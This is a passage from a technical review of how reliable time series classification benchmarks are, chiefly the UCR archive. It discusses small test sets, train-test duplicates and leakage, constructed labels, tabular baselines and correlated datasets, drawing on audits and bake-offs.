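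For example, two classifiers might each be right on 80% of 150 test series. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 32% of the series, and the standard error of the difference in their accuracies would be 4.6 percentage points. If exactly one were right on only 10% of the series, that standard error would fall to 2.6 points, which is less than the 3.3 points for either accuracy alone.

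Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that a contest can limit overfitting by announcing a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best, because contestants then learn much less about the test set from each attempt. A field that pays attention mainly to new records may behave a little like such a contest.

Neither explanation gives much reason to trust rankings on tiny datasets. Two classifiers that differ on 10% of BeetleFly's test series differ on only two of them, so one series can determine which classifier is ahead. Because the labels are public, researchers can also see every small change in the score, whether or not it sets a record.

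The average over the whole archive is more reliable. If 112 datasets each had 64 test series, with the same 10% difference, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.4 points. A 13.5-point lead over DTW would then be very unlikely to be due to an unlucky choice of test series, but HIVE-COTE 2's 0.7-point lead over MultiROCKET+Hydra would be less than two standard errors. Hardt's argument therefore supports the broad order of methods on the archive much better than the order at the top.

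It also assumes that no method's training data included the test data. Large, loosely controlled training collections may contain data similar to the test task, which threatens the validity of rankings too, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on Hardt's book. The same concern applies to pretrained time series classifiers such as Mantis.

### What changes when training data are plentiful

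The ImageNet and Kaggle results suggest that a ranking can hold on a new test set of the same kind, but they don't show that it would hold with a hundred times more training data. In *MONSTER*, Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) argue that we shouldn't expect it to, because the UCR archive and its multivariate counterpart favour methods that suit small datasets. Across the 142 datasets of the 2024 bake-off, the median training set has only 217 series.

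Their argument rests on two sources of error. Variance is error that depends on which training examples a method happened to receive, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows. Bias is error from patterns the method cannot represent, and more data do not remove it. Suppose one method has an error rate of 0.15 + 5/n after training on n examples, and a more flexible one has 0.05 + 30/n. With 217 examples, the first is better, at 17.3% against 18.8%. With 10,000 examples, the second is far better, at 5.3% against 15.1%.

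The numbers in that example are invented, but Dempster and colleagues found the same kind of crossing on satellite images of French farmland. A network with random filters did better than an ordinary two-layer network on small amounts of data but worse on large amounts. The results of Middlehurst and colleagues include a milder case, in which HIVE-COTE 2 has the best average rank on datasets with fewer than 300 training series and MultiROCKET+Hydra has the best on those with more.

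MONSTER contains 29 datasets, ranging in size from 10,299 series to over 59 million. They include brain recordings, insect wingbeats, phone sensor readings and hourly traffic counts. Dempster and colleagues tested seven methods with five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into fifths and tests on each fifth after training on the other four. These are the four methods with the lowest average error. ConvTran is a neural network that combines filters with attention, a way of relating distant points in a series.

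| Method | Type | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| QUANT | Statistics of intervals, with decision trees | 18.8% |
| ConvTran | Neural network | 19.5% |
| H-InceptionTime | Neural network | 19.7% |
| Hydra | Random filters, with a linear classifier | 22.7% |

QUANT has the lowest average error, but H-InceptionTime beats it on 17 of the 29 datasets, and the difference between them is not significant (p = 0.83). Both neural networks are significantly better than Hydra. H-InceptionTime has a lower error than Hydra on 24 datasets, but it took more than six days to train, compared with 48 minutes for Hydra.

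This fits the prediction that flexible neural networks do relatively better when data are plentiful. But it can't show that the archive's top methods would rank lower on larger datasets, because MONSTER's baseline results include neither HIVE-COTE 2 nor MultiROCKET+Hydra. They do include Hydra, but that is only half of the second method. Members of the MONSTER team had also invented QUANT, Hydra and ConvTran, so a rerun by other researchers would be useful.

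*The Meta-Learning Gap* (2025), a study of ten MONSTER datasets, rules out HIVE-COTE 2 as too slow to train on data of this size. In the 2024 bake-off, HIVE-COTE 2 took almost 66 hours on a single dataset. An accuracy ranking is of little help to someone with a million series if the top-ranked method takes too long to train on them.

Dempster and colleagues also question whether one overall ranking is useful. Someone who wants to classify brain recordings needs to know what works on brain recordings, and an average that includes satellite images may point to the wrong method. *Big Models, Small Gains* (2026) reports results for four fast classifiers on six MONSTER datasets, and their ranking changes with the dataset. On phone recordings of physical activities, MiniRocket, a faster relative of MultiROCKET, reaches 92.2% accuracy and QUANT comes last with 84.0%. On earthquake recordings, QUANT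 comes first with 91.1% and MiniRocket last with 73.9%.

### Series that record several variables

The University of East Anglia's multivariate archive was first released in 2018 with 30 datasets, in which each series records several variables, such as movement along three axes. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) expanded it to 133 problems in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*. They counted 54 new multivariate methods in papers from 2025 alone, which used an average of only 19 datasets each.

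Good methods were hard to tell apart on the old collection. In published accuracies for six classifiers on 25 of its datasets, ConvTran had the best average rank and HIVE-COTE 2 had the most wins, with no significant difference between them. *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) reports a similarly even result for two relatives of ROCKET. MiniRocket and MultiROCKET+Hydra each won on 12 of 25 datasets and drew on the other one.

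Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues ran 17 classifiers on the larger collection. HIVE-COTE 2 came first and was significantly better than MultiROCKET+Hydra, ROCKET, QUANT and the Arsenal, but not significantly better than the other three methods in the top eight. HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra had been the two leaders on the archive, but HIVE-COTE 2's lead was not significant in the direct comparison on 112 single-variable datasets.

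That result covers only the 74 datasets on which all 17 classifiers finished. Most failures came from limits on time and memory, including a limit of three days of computing per run. On the two largest datasets, only a program that always guesses the most common class finished. Leaving out such datasets favors slow methods, because their failures don't count against them. The team also ran each classifier only once, on the default split, so they did not test whether the ranking holds under resampling.

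Multiverse is also not a representative sample of all problems. More than three quarters of its datasets record movement or signals from the body, and 39 come from one collection of rehabilitation exercises. To reduce this imbalance and the computing required, the team recommends a core of 66 datasets for routine work. All 17 classifiers finished on only 42 of these, and methods that use features of intervals ranked slightly higher on those 42 than on the 74.

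A new method's ranking can also depend on the collection of datasets used to test it. Guillaume (2026) introduced FERRETS, a fast classifier that counts short patterns, much as BOSS does. On the UCR archive, FERRETS is behind HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra, and about level with MiniRocket and QUANT. On the Multiverse core, it is not significantly different from HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra, and is significantly better than MiniRocket and QUANT. A researcher who looked only at the UCR archive would have little reason to choose FERRETS over QUANT for a multivariate problem.

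## Do the datasets require methods that use temporal order?

Tabular classifiers, such as Rotation Forest, treat a dataset as a table with one row for each series and one column for each time step. Rearranging the columns would not affect their accuracy. Rotation Forest matched the average accuracy of 1-NN DTW in the 2017 bake-off. If a tabular classifier can classify a dataset accurately, a high score on that dataset is weak evidence that a method handles time series well.

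### The permutation test

To find out how many datasets depend on temporal order, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, shuffled the time steps, using the same random order for every training and test series. They then trained a classifier on the shuffled training set and compared its accuracy on the shuffled test set with the accuracy on the original data. They did this five times, with a new split and a new shuffle each time.

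The toy dataset below shows what the shuffle does. In class A, the two high points are next to each other, and in class B, a low point separates them. The shuffle puts the six points in the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2.

| Class | Original series | Shuffled series |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 |
| A | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| B | 0 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 |
| B | 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 |

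A program that looks for two high points side by side classifies all four original series correctly, but only one of the shuffled ones. Retraining can't fully fix this because class A no longer has a distinctive shape. Points that used to be neighbours are now two, three or four places apart, depending on where they started.

The shuffle makes no difference to a tabular classifier. Euclidean distance sums the same six squared differences in a different order, so the two class A series are still 2 apart, and each is still only √2 (about 1.41) from both class B series. If 1-NN labels each series using the other three, it therefore gets all four wrong both before and after the shuffle.

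The result is different if the high points never move. Suppose every series in class A looked like the first row and every series in class B like the third. After the shuffle, every series in class A and none in class B would contain the pattern 1 0 1, so a program that looks for local shapes could learn this new pattern and do as well as before.

Zhang and colleagues ran the test with MiniRocket and catch22, which both normally rely on order. They counted a dataset as barely affected if its average accuracy did not fall, or fell by no more than the standard deviation of the original runs plus that of the shuffled runs. The shuffle barely affected 38 of the 112 equal-length datasets (34%) with MiniRocket and 36 (32%) with catch22. With each method, average accuracy on 12 of these datasets was at least as high after the shuffle. When they doubled the allowed drop, the counts rose to 55 and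 56, about half the datasets.

Even the stricter rule allows a large fall in accuracy. If both sets of runs vary equally, the limit is about 3.2 times the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages, and the looser rule allows twice that. On BeetleFly, where chance alone could give a standard deviation of nine points, accuracy could fall by 18 points and the stricter rule would still count the dataset as barely affected. The figure of one third is therefore best read as the share of datasets on which five runs found no clear harm, and the figure of one half comes from a rule too loose to rely on.

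A separate comparison gives some support to the lower figure. By the same rule, Rotation Forest on the original data was close to HIVE-COTE 2 on 44 datasets, and the shuffle barely affected most of these.

A classifier can also do well on shuffled series that have no patterns in fixed places, because shuffling doesn't change a series' mean or standard deviation. If the data haven't been normalised, these can be enough to separate the classes. Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023), in *Never a Dull Moment*, gave a simple classifier only the mean and standard deviation of each series. It did better than chance on 69 of the archive's 128 datasets and made no errors on two. But a classifier can beat chance and still be far from accurate, and adding the catch22 features raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 percentage points on the 124 datasets where the team could compute them.

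### Tabular classifiers as a sanity check

*Back to Basics* (Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) addressed the question more directly by running ordinary tabular classifiers on the archive. It used a random forest and three linear methods (ridge, logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, the 1936 method in Hand's comparison), all with default settings. On each of 109 single-variable datasets, it compared the best of these four methods with the best of ROCKET, MiniRocket and MultiROCKET.

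The tabular methods matched or beat the methods that use temporal order on 19.2% of the datasets. They trailed by less than ten points on another 31.1%, and by ten points or more on 49.5%. On 25 multivariate datasets, the corresponding shares were about 28%, 28% and 44%.

Dhariyal and colleagues emphasise that tabular methods came within ten percentage points of accuracy on about half of the datasets. But ten points is many times the gap between the leading methods. On GunPoint, which falls within that margin, the random forest mislabels about 12 of the 150 test series and MultiROCKET mislabels none. Some of the tabular methods' wins are also tiny. On Wine, linear discriminant analysis beats MultiROCKET by a single test series.

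The results vary greatly with the kind of data. The table shows the highest average accuracy that any one method on each side achieved.

| Kind of data | Datasets | Best tabular method | Best ROCKET method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drink spectra | 8 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Simulated series | 8 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Image outlines | 31 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Sensors | 20 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Motion | 17 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
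| Electrical devices | 8 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Pressures in pigs | 3 | 0.16 | 0.94 |

The results on spectra confirm what Bagnall and colleagues noticed in 2017, and EthanolLevel, which was added to the archive after their study, is a new example. Linear discriminant analysis classified 91% of its 500 test series correctly, and the best ROCKET method 62%. But the random forest, which also ignores order, classified only 48% correctly, so ignoring order was not enough to do well, and the linear methods seem to have suited these spectra for some further reason.

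Across all 109 datasets, the random forest had an average accuracy of 74% and MultiROCKET 86%. The two kinds of method score about the same on datasets that don't need temporal order, so those datasets are more likely to shrink the average lead than to create it. The tabular methods were much faster, though. The random forest took under a minute to get through all the datasets, compared with 73 minutes for MultiROCKET. Running a tabular method first therefore adds very little time, and it shows how much of the accuracy is achievable without a specialised method.

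### Fixed positions as the cause

Swelam and colleagues explain both results the same way: "once patterns sit at near-fixed positions, time steps become features". If the peak that separates two classes is always at point 40, a classifier can tell them apart by the value in column 40 of the table, without using the fact that point 40 comes between points 39 and 41.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens. In some datasets, the positions match exactly. Every series in Strawberry is a spectrum, so a given point always represents the same wavelength. In others, careful cropping leaves the patterns in nearly the same place in every series, which is one consequence of the preparation that Hu and colleagues had criticised. Zhang and colleagues give the example of UMD, a simulated dataset in which the patterns that distinguish the classes shift only slightly and keep nearly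 the same shape within each class.

They then tested the explanation by moving the patterns. Their altered version of the archive, UCR Augmented, adds artificial data to both ends of every z-normalised series. The total length of this padding is the same for every series in a dataset, from 10% to 50% of the original length, but the share placed at the front is random. If a series has 100 points and the padding has 20, a peak at point 40 can end up anywhere from point 40 to point 60. The padding is a random walk that starts from the first or last value of the series and moves in very small steps.

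Zhang and colleagues ran seven classifiers on the altered datasets, except for seven datasets on which some classifiers were too slow. All seven classifiers became significantly less accurate, even with the shortest padding. Rotation Forest fell to last place, significantly behind all the others, as expected if it relied on fixed positions. CIF, the forerunner of DrCIF, also dropped sharply in the ranking, because it measures the same intervals in every series. MiniRocket and WEASEL were less affected. The shapelet transform classifier (STC), which looks for a pattern wherever it occurs, was affected least, and MiniRocket's lead over it was no longer significant.

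These results are good evidence that fixed positions help tabular methods. They are less informative about how much accuracy each method would lose, because Zhang and colleagues compare the losses mainly by p-values and ranks, and a p-value can be tiny even if a method loses only half a point on nearly every dataset. Zhang and colleagues also did not test HIVE-COTE 2 or MultiROCKET+Hydra. HIVE-COTE 2 contains both STC and DrCIF, so its result would be hard to predict.

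### Are the artificial shifts realistic?

The shifts make sense for recordings of events. A program that cuts gestures out of a continuous stream will start some too early and others too late, and a useful classifier has to cope with that. But the padding is almost a flat line, much simpler than real data. Its steps have a standard deviation of 0.01, while the series has a standard deviation of 1, so after 50 steps the padding has typically moved by only 0.07. In a real recording, the actor in GunPoint might be walking or scratching an ear just before drawing the gun, and those movements could resemble one of the classes.

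For spectra, the shifts are unrealistic in the opposite direction. A spectrometer records the wavelength of every reading, so a random shift discards information a chemist would always have. Shifts also discard known information in Chinatown, a dataset of pedestrian counts in Melbourne where the task is to tell weekdays from weekends, because anyone with the counts would also know the time of day. The starting point on the outline of a leaf or bone is arbitrary, but the outline is a closed loop, so a natural shift would move some points from the start to the end without adding anything.

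Zhang and colleagues considered removing the datasets that resemble tables, but decided against it because the archive would lose many datasets and the boundary is blurred. For most of these datasets, they could conclude only that order adds little information beyond the fixed positions, not that it is irrelevant.

### Stronger tabular models

Later work has used much more capable tabular classifiers. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on many synthetic tables, so it can label the rows of a new table without further training. In *Mantis*, Feofanov, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave it the raw series from all 128 datasets, with each time step as a column. Its average accuracy was 78.1%, compared with 82.0% for their own time series model, Mantis, but it had the highest win rate of the ten models they compared. They conclude that a considerable portion of the datasets are "nearly tabular".

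Their breakdown fits the idea that time steps can act as features. TabPFN was slightly ahead of Mantis on series shorter than 144 points (86.5% to 85.4%) but well behind on those with 720 points or more (66.1% to 74.8%). It also led when there were at least 400 training series. With enough examples, a tabular classifier can learn to recognise a pattern separately at each position where it might occur.

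*In-Context Time Series Classification with Random Convolutional Features* (Cüppers and Vreeken, 2026) instead gave a newer version of TabPFN the features that MultiROCKET and Hydra compute, which do depend on order. On the 112 datasets and 30 resamples of the 2024 bake-off, this combination ranked higher on average than HIVE-COTE 2, but the difference was not significant and the average accuracies differed by only 0.001. It was significantly better than MultiROCKET+Hydra, which uses the same kinds of feature with a linear classifier. Part of the recent progress on the archive may therefore come from better general-purpose classifiers rather than better ways of handling time.

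### Real problems that do not need order

A problem that a tabular classifier can solve may still be worth solving. In several of the large MONSTER datasets, each position in the series has a fixed meaning. One dataset contains hourly traffic counts, and the task is to identify the day of the week. Column 9 always holds the count for the same hour. Another uses satellite images of one region of France taken on 24 dates, and the task is to identify the crop or other land cover in each pixel. Because crops grow and ripen at particular times of year, the date of a change can matter as much as its shape.

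In their tests on MONSTER, Dempster and colleagues included a tabular baseline, a forest of decision trees that works on the raw values. Its average error was 27.4%, compared with 18.8% for QUANT. But much of that gap came from sound recordings, where a whale call or a wingbeat can start at any moment. The baseline had a lower error than Hydra on 14 of the 29 datasets. On a reduced version of the French data, all seven methods except the baseline and QUANT performed poorly.

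Henderson and colleagues found a medical example in brain scans of 166 people, 48 of whom had schizophrenia. A classifier that used only the mean and standard deviation of activity in each of 82 brain regions reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) of 67.5%. Adding the catch22 features lowered this to 63.6%. Accuracy may have fallen because the extra features raised the number of inputs from 164 to 1,968, which is a lot for a dataset of 166 people, so the result doesn't prove that the order of the measurements is uninformative.

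A classifier will work in practice only if the cue it uses is still there in new data. A wavelength or a calendar date will be, but the cue in GunPointOldVersusYoung, one of the two datasets that Henderson and colleagues solved perfectly with the mean and standard deviation, is much less likely to be. The dataset's classes are footage from 2003 and footage from 2018. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the classes differ because the young actor was shorter than the old one, but the same two people appear in both sets of recordings. A change in camera position seems a more likely cause, and another such change could make the classifier fail.

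The archive has included spectra since the beginning. Both spectra and outlines are ordered sequences, although neither is measured over time. Dhariyal and colleagues question whether datasets that tabular methods can solve belong in a time series benchmark. Spectra clearly belong there for someone who analyses them, and the tabular results on them are directly useful to that person, but someone who has to find an umpire's signals in a cricket match can learn very little from the same scores.

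## Do the labels and test sets represent real prediction problems?

PigAirwayPressure, one of the archive's three pig datasets, comes from a medical experiment. Researchers sedated 52 healthy pigs, let each one rest for half an hour and then bled it at 20 millilitres a minute, while a bedside monitor measured airway pressure and two blood pressures 250 times a second. Doctors usually can't detect a slow internal bleed until 10 to 15 minutes after it starts. In *Classification of Time Sequences using Graphs of Temporal Constraints* (2017), Guillame-Bert and Dubrawski used the recordings to try to detect bleeding after two minutes.

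Each pig's data was all in either the training set or the test set, so a classifier had to recognise bleeding in a pig it had not been trained on. 1-NN with DTW was right 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own method, which looks for events that follow each other at particular intervals, was right 91.3% of the time.

In the archive's version, the task is to identify which of the 52 pigs a series came from, so series from the same pig have the same label whether they were recorded before or during the bleeding. A perfect classifier therefore has to ignore the difference that the original study was about. The ROCKET methods' average accuracy of 94% on the three pig datasets is not evidence that they could detect a bleed.

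The split also makes the task easier. For each pig, the training set contains the first 2,000 measurements from before the bleeding and the first 2,000 from during it, or about eight seconds of each. The test set contains the next two stretches of the same recordings. Some test series therefore begin at the moment a training series ends.

Dau and colleagues, who built these datasets, called them "interesting and challenging". The recordings start at arbitrary points in the pig's breathing or heartbeat, so a distance measure may have to allow for shifts. Each of the 52 classes has only two training series and covers both a healthy and an injured state. These are good reasons to expect the data to be hard to classify, but they don't show who would need to classify it.

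### How the audit worked

Swelam and colleagues named their November 2026 audit after these pigs. They traced all 128 datasets back through the source study, the labelling and the training/test split, and filled in two fields for each stage. The table shows the fields for PigAirwayPressure.

| Field | Possible entries | PigAirwayPressure |
|---|---|---|
| Source publication | Free text | The bleeding study |
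| Original task | Real, toy or none | Real: is the pig bleeding? |
| Data origin | Temporal, ordered but not temporal, or synthetic | Temporal |
| Label origin | Source task, metadata, instance identity or redefined | Instance identity |
| Split provenance | Free text | Curators: earlier stretches for training, later ones for testing |
| Split leakage | Separated, concern, unclear, related periods or generated | Concern |

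A task is real if somebody outside the paper needed the prediction, and a toy if researchers staged or generated the data to demonstrate a method. A dataset fails on its label if the original task was a toy, if there was no original task, or if the archive's label differs from the one the source study wanted to predict. It fails on its split if the last entry is "concern". Neither verdict takes the data's origin into account. However, Swelam and colleagues doubt that spectra and outlines test the same abilities as recordings over time, and cite Zhang and colleagues' shuffling test in support.

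A tag on each entry shows whether its evidence is a passage in a source document, a property of the archive's data files, an inference from either, or an inference about how someone would use the classifier.

AI agents did most of the reading. One agent followed the links to the source study, drafted the entries and quoted the sentences supporting them, with instructions not to fill gaps from memory. A second agent read the sources before seeing the draft, then checked every decisive claim against them. Two more agents, Claude Opus and GPT Astra, each worked out the verdicts again from the finished records, and another agent reconciled the two sets. The human authors decided the verdict whenever the agents disagreed or had low confidence, and went back to the sources for contested datasets.

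People therefore did not decide every verdict, and Swelam and colleagues give no error rate for the verdicts on which the agents agreed. Two agents could easily misread a vague description in the same way. But the records are public, so anyone who knows a dataset can check its entry.

### Labels the source studies did not use

By these rules, 52 of the 128 datasets have constructed tasks, meaning their labels do not come from a real prediction problem. Swelam and colleagues sort these datasets into four groups.

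| Kind of label | Datasets | Example | Purpose of the source data | Label in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of the recording | 13 | ItalyPowerDemand | Records of electricity demand, with nothing to classify | Colder or warmer half of the year |
| Identity | 14 | CinCECGTorso | Finding the place and extent of heart damage | Which of four people |
| A replacement task | 13 | HouseTwenty | Monitoring electricity use in homes | Whole house, or washer and dryer only |
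| A toy task | 17 | ShapeletSim | Demonstrating shapelet methods | Which of two shapes is hidden in noise |

The numbers add up to 57 because five datasets belong to two groups. In GunPointMaleVersusFemale, for example, the curators staged the recordings and the label is the actor's sex. Because there was only one actor of each sex, a classifier can classify every recording correctly by telling the two actors apart.

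The other 76 datasets count as real tasks, including four whose origins are too poorly documented to judge. Half of them, 38, contain measurements over time, and the other 38 contain spectra, outlines and other ordered data. Swelam and colleagues emphasise that only 38 of the 128 datasets are real tasks measured over time, but that figure leaves out real problems with other kinds of data, such as detecting the alcohol level in a bottle of whisky from its spectrum. The better count of datasets that represent problems people needed to solve is 76.

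Even that figure depends on what the original researchers happened to be studying. The three AllGestureWiimote datasets contain movements of a games controller, and the task is to recognise the gesture. They count as constructed because those researchers wanted to identify the user. Two other Wiimote datasets, in which the label is the user, count as real. Yet recognising gestures is surely at least as useful for a games controller as recognising its user.

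Several other constructed labels seem reasonable. The Worms task is to tell normal worms from four kinds of mutant, which a geneticist might well want to do. The FiftyWords task is to recognise words in old manuscripts. The source study also matched words by identity, and the curators only defined the set of 50. At the other extreme, the MoteStrain task is to tell whether a signal comes from a humidity sensor or a temperature sensor, which whoever installed the sensors already knows.

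Swelam and colleagues concede in the audit's appendix that a derived label does not by itself make a task invalid. They are harsher in the main text, where they compare all 52 tasks to the pretext tasks of self-supervised learning. These are artificial tasks used to train a model before its intended task, and a high score on them is an unreliable guide to later performance. The comparison is plausible, but they did not measure how unreliable scores on the archive's constructed tasks are. The pig recordings would allow a direct test. Researchers could rank a dozen classifiers by how well they identify individual pigs, rank them again by how well they detect bleeding in pigs they were not trained on, and compare the two rankings.

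### Test series that are also in the training set

The table shows the audit's verdicts on the default splits.

| Verdict | Datasets | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 41 | The sets share identical series, or a source that ought to be new in the test set |
| Unclear | 65 | Too little information to check |
| Separated | 7 | The relevant sources differ between the sets |
| Related periods | 7 | Different days or windows from one ongoing process |
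| Generated | 8 | Artificial data, which this check does not cover |

The first two rows cover 106 datasets, or 83% of the archive. For most of these datasets the problem is missing records, so the figure doesn't mean that 83% of the splits are faulty. Meat, for instance, contains spectra from 60 samples, each measured twice. If one measurement of a sample is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the test is easier than it looks, but nobody can tell from the files whether this happened.

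Duplicates are the clearest kind of leakage. A script that compared the exact values of every series found 17 datasets with at least one test series that is also in the training set. A classifier can label such a series by recalling the training label, without learning anything general about the class.

In Crop, each series follows one pixel of a satellite image through a growing season, and the label is the type of land cover. Of the 16,800 test series, 2,753 (16.4%) duplicate a training series. MiniRocket's accuracy is 0.992 on the duplicates and 0.722 on the other 14,047. Its accuracy on the whole test set is therefore

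(2,753 × 0.992 + 14,047 × 0.722) / 16,800 ≈ 0.766

This is 4.4 percentage points higher than its accuracy on unseen series. The calculation assumes that the duplicates would have been as hard to classify as the rest if they had also been unseen. If they come from large, uniform fields, they may have been easy anyway, and the overstatement would be smaller.

The old baseline, 1-NN, gains even more from duplicates than MiniRocket does. A duplicate's nearest neighbour is its own copy, at a distance of zero, and no duplicates in Crop have conflicting labels, so 1-NN must classify all 2,753 correctly. Its accuracy on the whole test set is 71.2% in the curators' results, which means it scores only 65.5% on the other test cases. Removing the duplicates would increase MiniRocket's lead from about 5.5 points to 6.7.

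How much duplicates inflate accuracy depends on both their number and how well the classifier does on the rest of the test set. In PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series (37%) are duplicates, the largest share in the UCR archive. But MiniRocket makes only one mistake on the other 113, an accuracy of 99.1%, so the duplicates add just 0.3 percentage points. Worms has a much smaller share, 10 of 77 (13%), yet its duplicates add almost four points because MiniRocket is right on only about 70% of the remaining series.

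Duplicates can also lower a score. In ElectricDevices, 54 groups of identical series have members with different labels, so no classifier can label every copy correctly. Most of the duplicates are days when an appliance was simply on or off, so two unrelated homes could have produced the same series by chance. MiniRocket's accuracy is 0.365 on the duplicates and 0.752 on the rest.

Five of the 17 datasets have only one duplicate in the test set. Applying the Crop calculation to all 17 and averaging over the archive's 128 datasets gives an overstatement of about 0.1 points for MiniRocket. Exact duplicates therefore matter to anyone who uses Crop or Worms alone, but they barely affect averages over the archive.

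### Familiar people and recordings

The other 24 datasets with leakage have no exact duplicates, but their training and test sets share a person, device or recording session that should have been new in the test set. The task determines what should be new. A program that recognises anyone's hand movements needs to be tested on new people, while one that identifies known people needs to be tested on recordings of those people from another occasion.

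In SemgHandMovementCh2, the label is the type of grasp, and all five people appear in both the training and test sets. In ECG200, all 200 heartbeats come from one recording of one patient. Wafer contains six sensor traces for each silicon wafer, recorded during manufacture. The archive treats the traces as separate series, and every training series has another trace of the same wafer in the test set. A high score on Wafer is therefore weak evidence that a classifier could detect a defect in a new wafer.

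Two datasets that the curators built from the same recordings give an idea of how much this can matter. Four people wearing a smartwatch each repeated six gestures in two sessions, a few days apart. In GesturePebbleZ1, the training data come from the first session and the test data from the second. In GesturePebbleZ2, the training data come from two of the people and the test data from the other two. The table compares the baseline error rates that Dau and colleagues published for the test sets with those they got by classifying each training series using the other training series.

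| Dataset | What is new in the test set | Euclidean, training | Euclidean, test | DTW, training | DTW, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GesturePebbleZ1 | The session | 15.9% | 26.7% | 4.5% | 17.4% |
| GesturePebbleZ2 | The people | 17.1% | 32.9% | 2.1% | 22.2% |

DTW misclassifies only 2.1% of the series in GesturePebbleZ2 when the nearest neighbour can come from the same person, but more than a fifth when it must come from someone else. Part of this increase comes from tuning DTW's warping window to the training data, but Euclidean distance has no such setting and its error still nearly doubles. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but the increase is much larger than any the duplicates cause. If other shared-source datasets behave similarly, their scores could greatly overstate accuracy on new users.

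Swelam and colleagues list GesturePebbleZ1 as a concern because all the test users also appear in the training data, but whether that is a problem depends on how people would use the watch. If each owner trained it first, testing the same people in a later session would be the right test. GesturePebbleZ2 would be the better test for a watch that had to work without being trained by its owner.

Resampling, the usual remedy for small test sets, can make leakage worse by mixing sources that the original split kept apart. In EthanolLevel, the whisky dataset, no type of bottle appears in both the training and test sets, because the researchers wanted to detect alcohol rather than differences between bottles. Dau and colleagues give it as an example of a dataset that should not be resampled in the ordinary way.

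### One recording counted several times

A classifier's results on the three pig datasets are likely to be similar because the datasets share the same animals, labels and sessions. Treating them as independent gives one experiment triple weight in an average rank.

Treating related datasets as independent also exaggerates statistical significance. If one method beats another on all six of six independent datasets, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, which counts as significant. But suppose the six datasets are three channels from each of two experiments, and the channels of an experiment always favour the same method. Then there are only two independent results, and two wins out of two give a p-value of 2/4, or 0.5, which is not significant.

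Real channels don't agree completely. If there are m channels and the differences between two methods have a correlation of r from one channel to another, the channels together are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent datasets. With three channels and a correlation of 0.8, that is 3/2.6, or 1.15.

Judging by their names and descriptions, at least 18 of the 128 datasets come from six sets of multichannel recordings: the pigs, the cricket signals, eye movements and three collections of hand gestures. In the worst case, where results agree completely within each set, an average over the archive would be only as precise as one over 99 independent datasets. If the ten datasets of finger-bone outlines and the four versions of GunPoint were treated as two more groups, that number would fall to 61. The 0.7 points a researcher could gain by picking the luckiest of ten variants would then become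 about one point.

That is more than HIVE-COTE 2's lead over MultiROCKET+Hydra, so correlated datasets are another reason not to rely on the order of the top few methods. Keeping only one channel of each recording would prevent the same recording from counting more than once, but it would also discard useful tests of whether a method works on different kinds of signal.

### Would the rankings change?

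Swelam and colleagues did not rerun the archive's comparisons without the datasets they criticise, so their audit does not show that any ranking would change. The published averages do put a limit on how much the constructed tasks could affect the comparisons.

HIVE-COTE 2's lead over DTW in the 2024 bake-off probably doesn't come only from datasets with constructed tasks, which make up 45 of the 112 in the main comparison according to the audit. For HIVE-COTE 2 to have no lead on the other 67, its lead on those 45 would have to average about 34 points. But the curators' baseline results for 23 of the 45 show that DTW mislabels only 15% of their test series on average, so no method could lead it by more than 15 points on average there. The lead on the remaining 22 would then have to average more than 50 points. Yet Guillame-Bert and Dubrawski, who used more training data than the default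 splits provide, found that DTW's error rate was below 6% on seven of those 22.

HIVE-COTE 2's advantage over DTW must therefore extend to the datasets with real tasks. The same argument doesn't establish the order of the leading methods, because a shift of half a point on a few dozen datasets could reverse it. It also doesn't rule out that newer methods gain more when the test data comes from people and sessions seen in training, in which case part of their lead would disappear on new ones. Checking this would require person and session identifiers, which are missing for half the archive.

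The people who wrote the audit also have interests of their own. Four of the five helped to write *TimEE* (2026), which introduces a rival classifier and reports its accuracy on the UCR datasets. Two of the five helped to create TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data that admits only real prediction problems, and they hold it up as a model. These interests partly conflict, since *TimEE* relies on the archive that the audit criticises. They don't affect the number of duplicates, which anyone can count by running the published script, but they are a reason to seek a second opinion on what counts as a real task.

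The archive's curators do not appear to have replied to the audit as of early December 2026, only weeks after its release. They had already conceded some of its points in 2018. In that year's briefing document, Dau and colleagues say the archive is arguably "at best a poor proxy" for real-world problems. In their 2018 paper, they admit that the documentation is poor and explain that the archive began as a small project for Keogh's laboratory, which did not expect it to grow so large. They also acknowledge that a classifier might solve GunPointOldVersusYoung by detecting differences in equipment instead of age.

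For the 2018 release, the curators asked that each new dataset have a detailed description from its donor or an associated published paper. This improved the documentation but did not produce more realistic tasks. By the audit's rules, 24 of the 43 datasets added that year (56%) have constructed tasks, compared with 28 of the 85 older ones (33%). A dataset could meet the new requirement even if nobody needed the prediction.

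## Similar disputes over anomaly detection and forecasting benchmarks

Keogh has also argued that other people's benchmarks for anomaly detection create an illusion of progress. Anomaly detection is the task of finding the unusual stretch in a series, such as one irregular beat in an hour of heartbeats. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the four collections that most papers on the task used. Yahoo's contains web traffic and artificial series, NASA's contains spacecraft readings, and OMNI contains readings from 28 servers. The software company Numenta's collection is more varied and includes taxi demand in New York.

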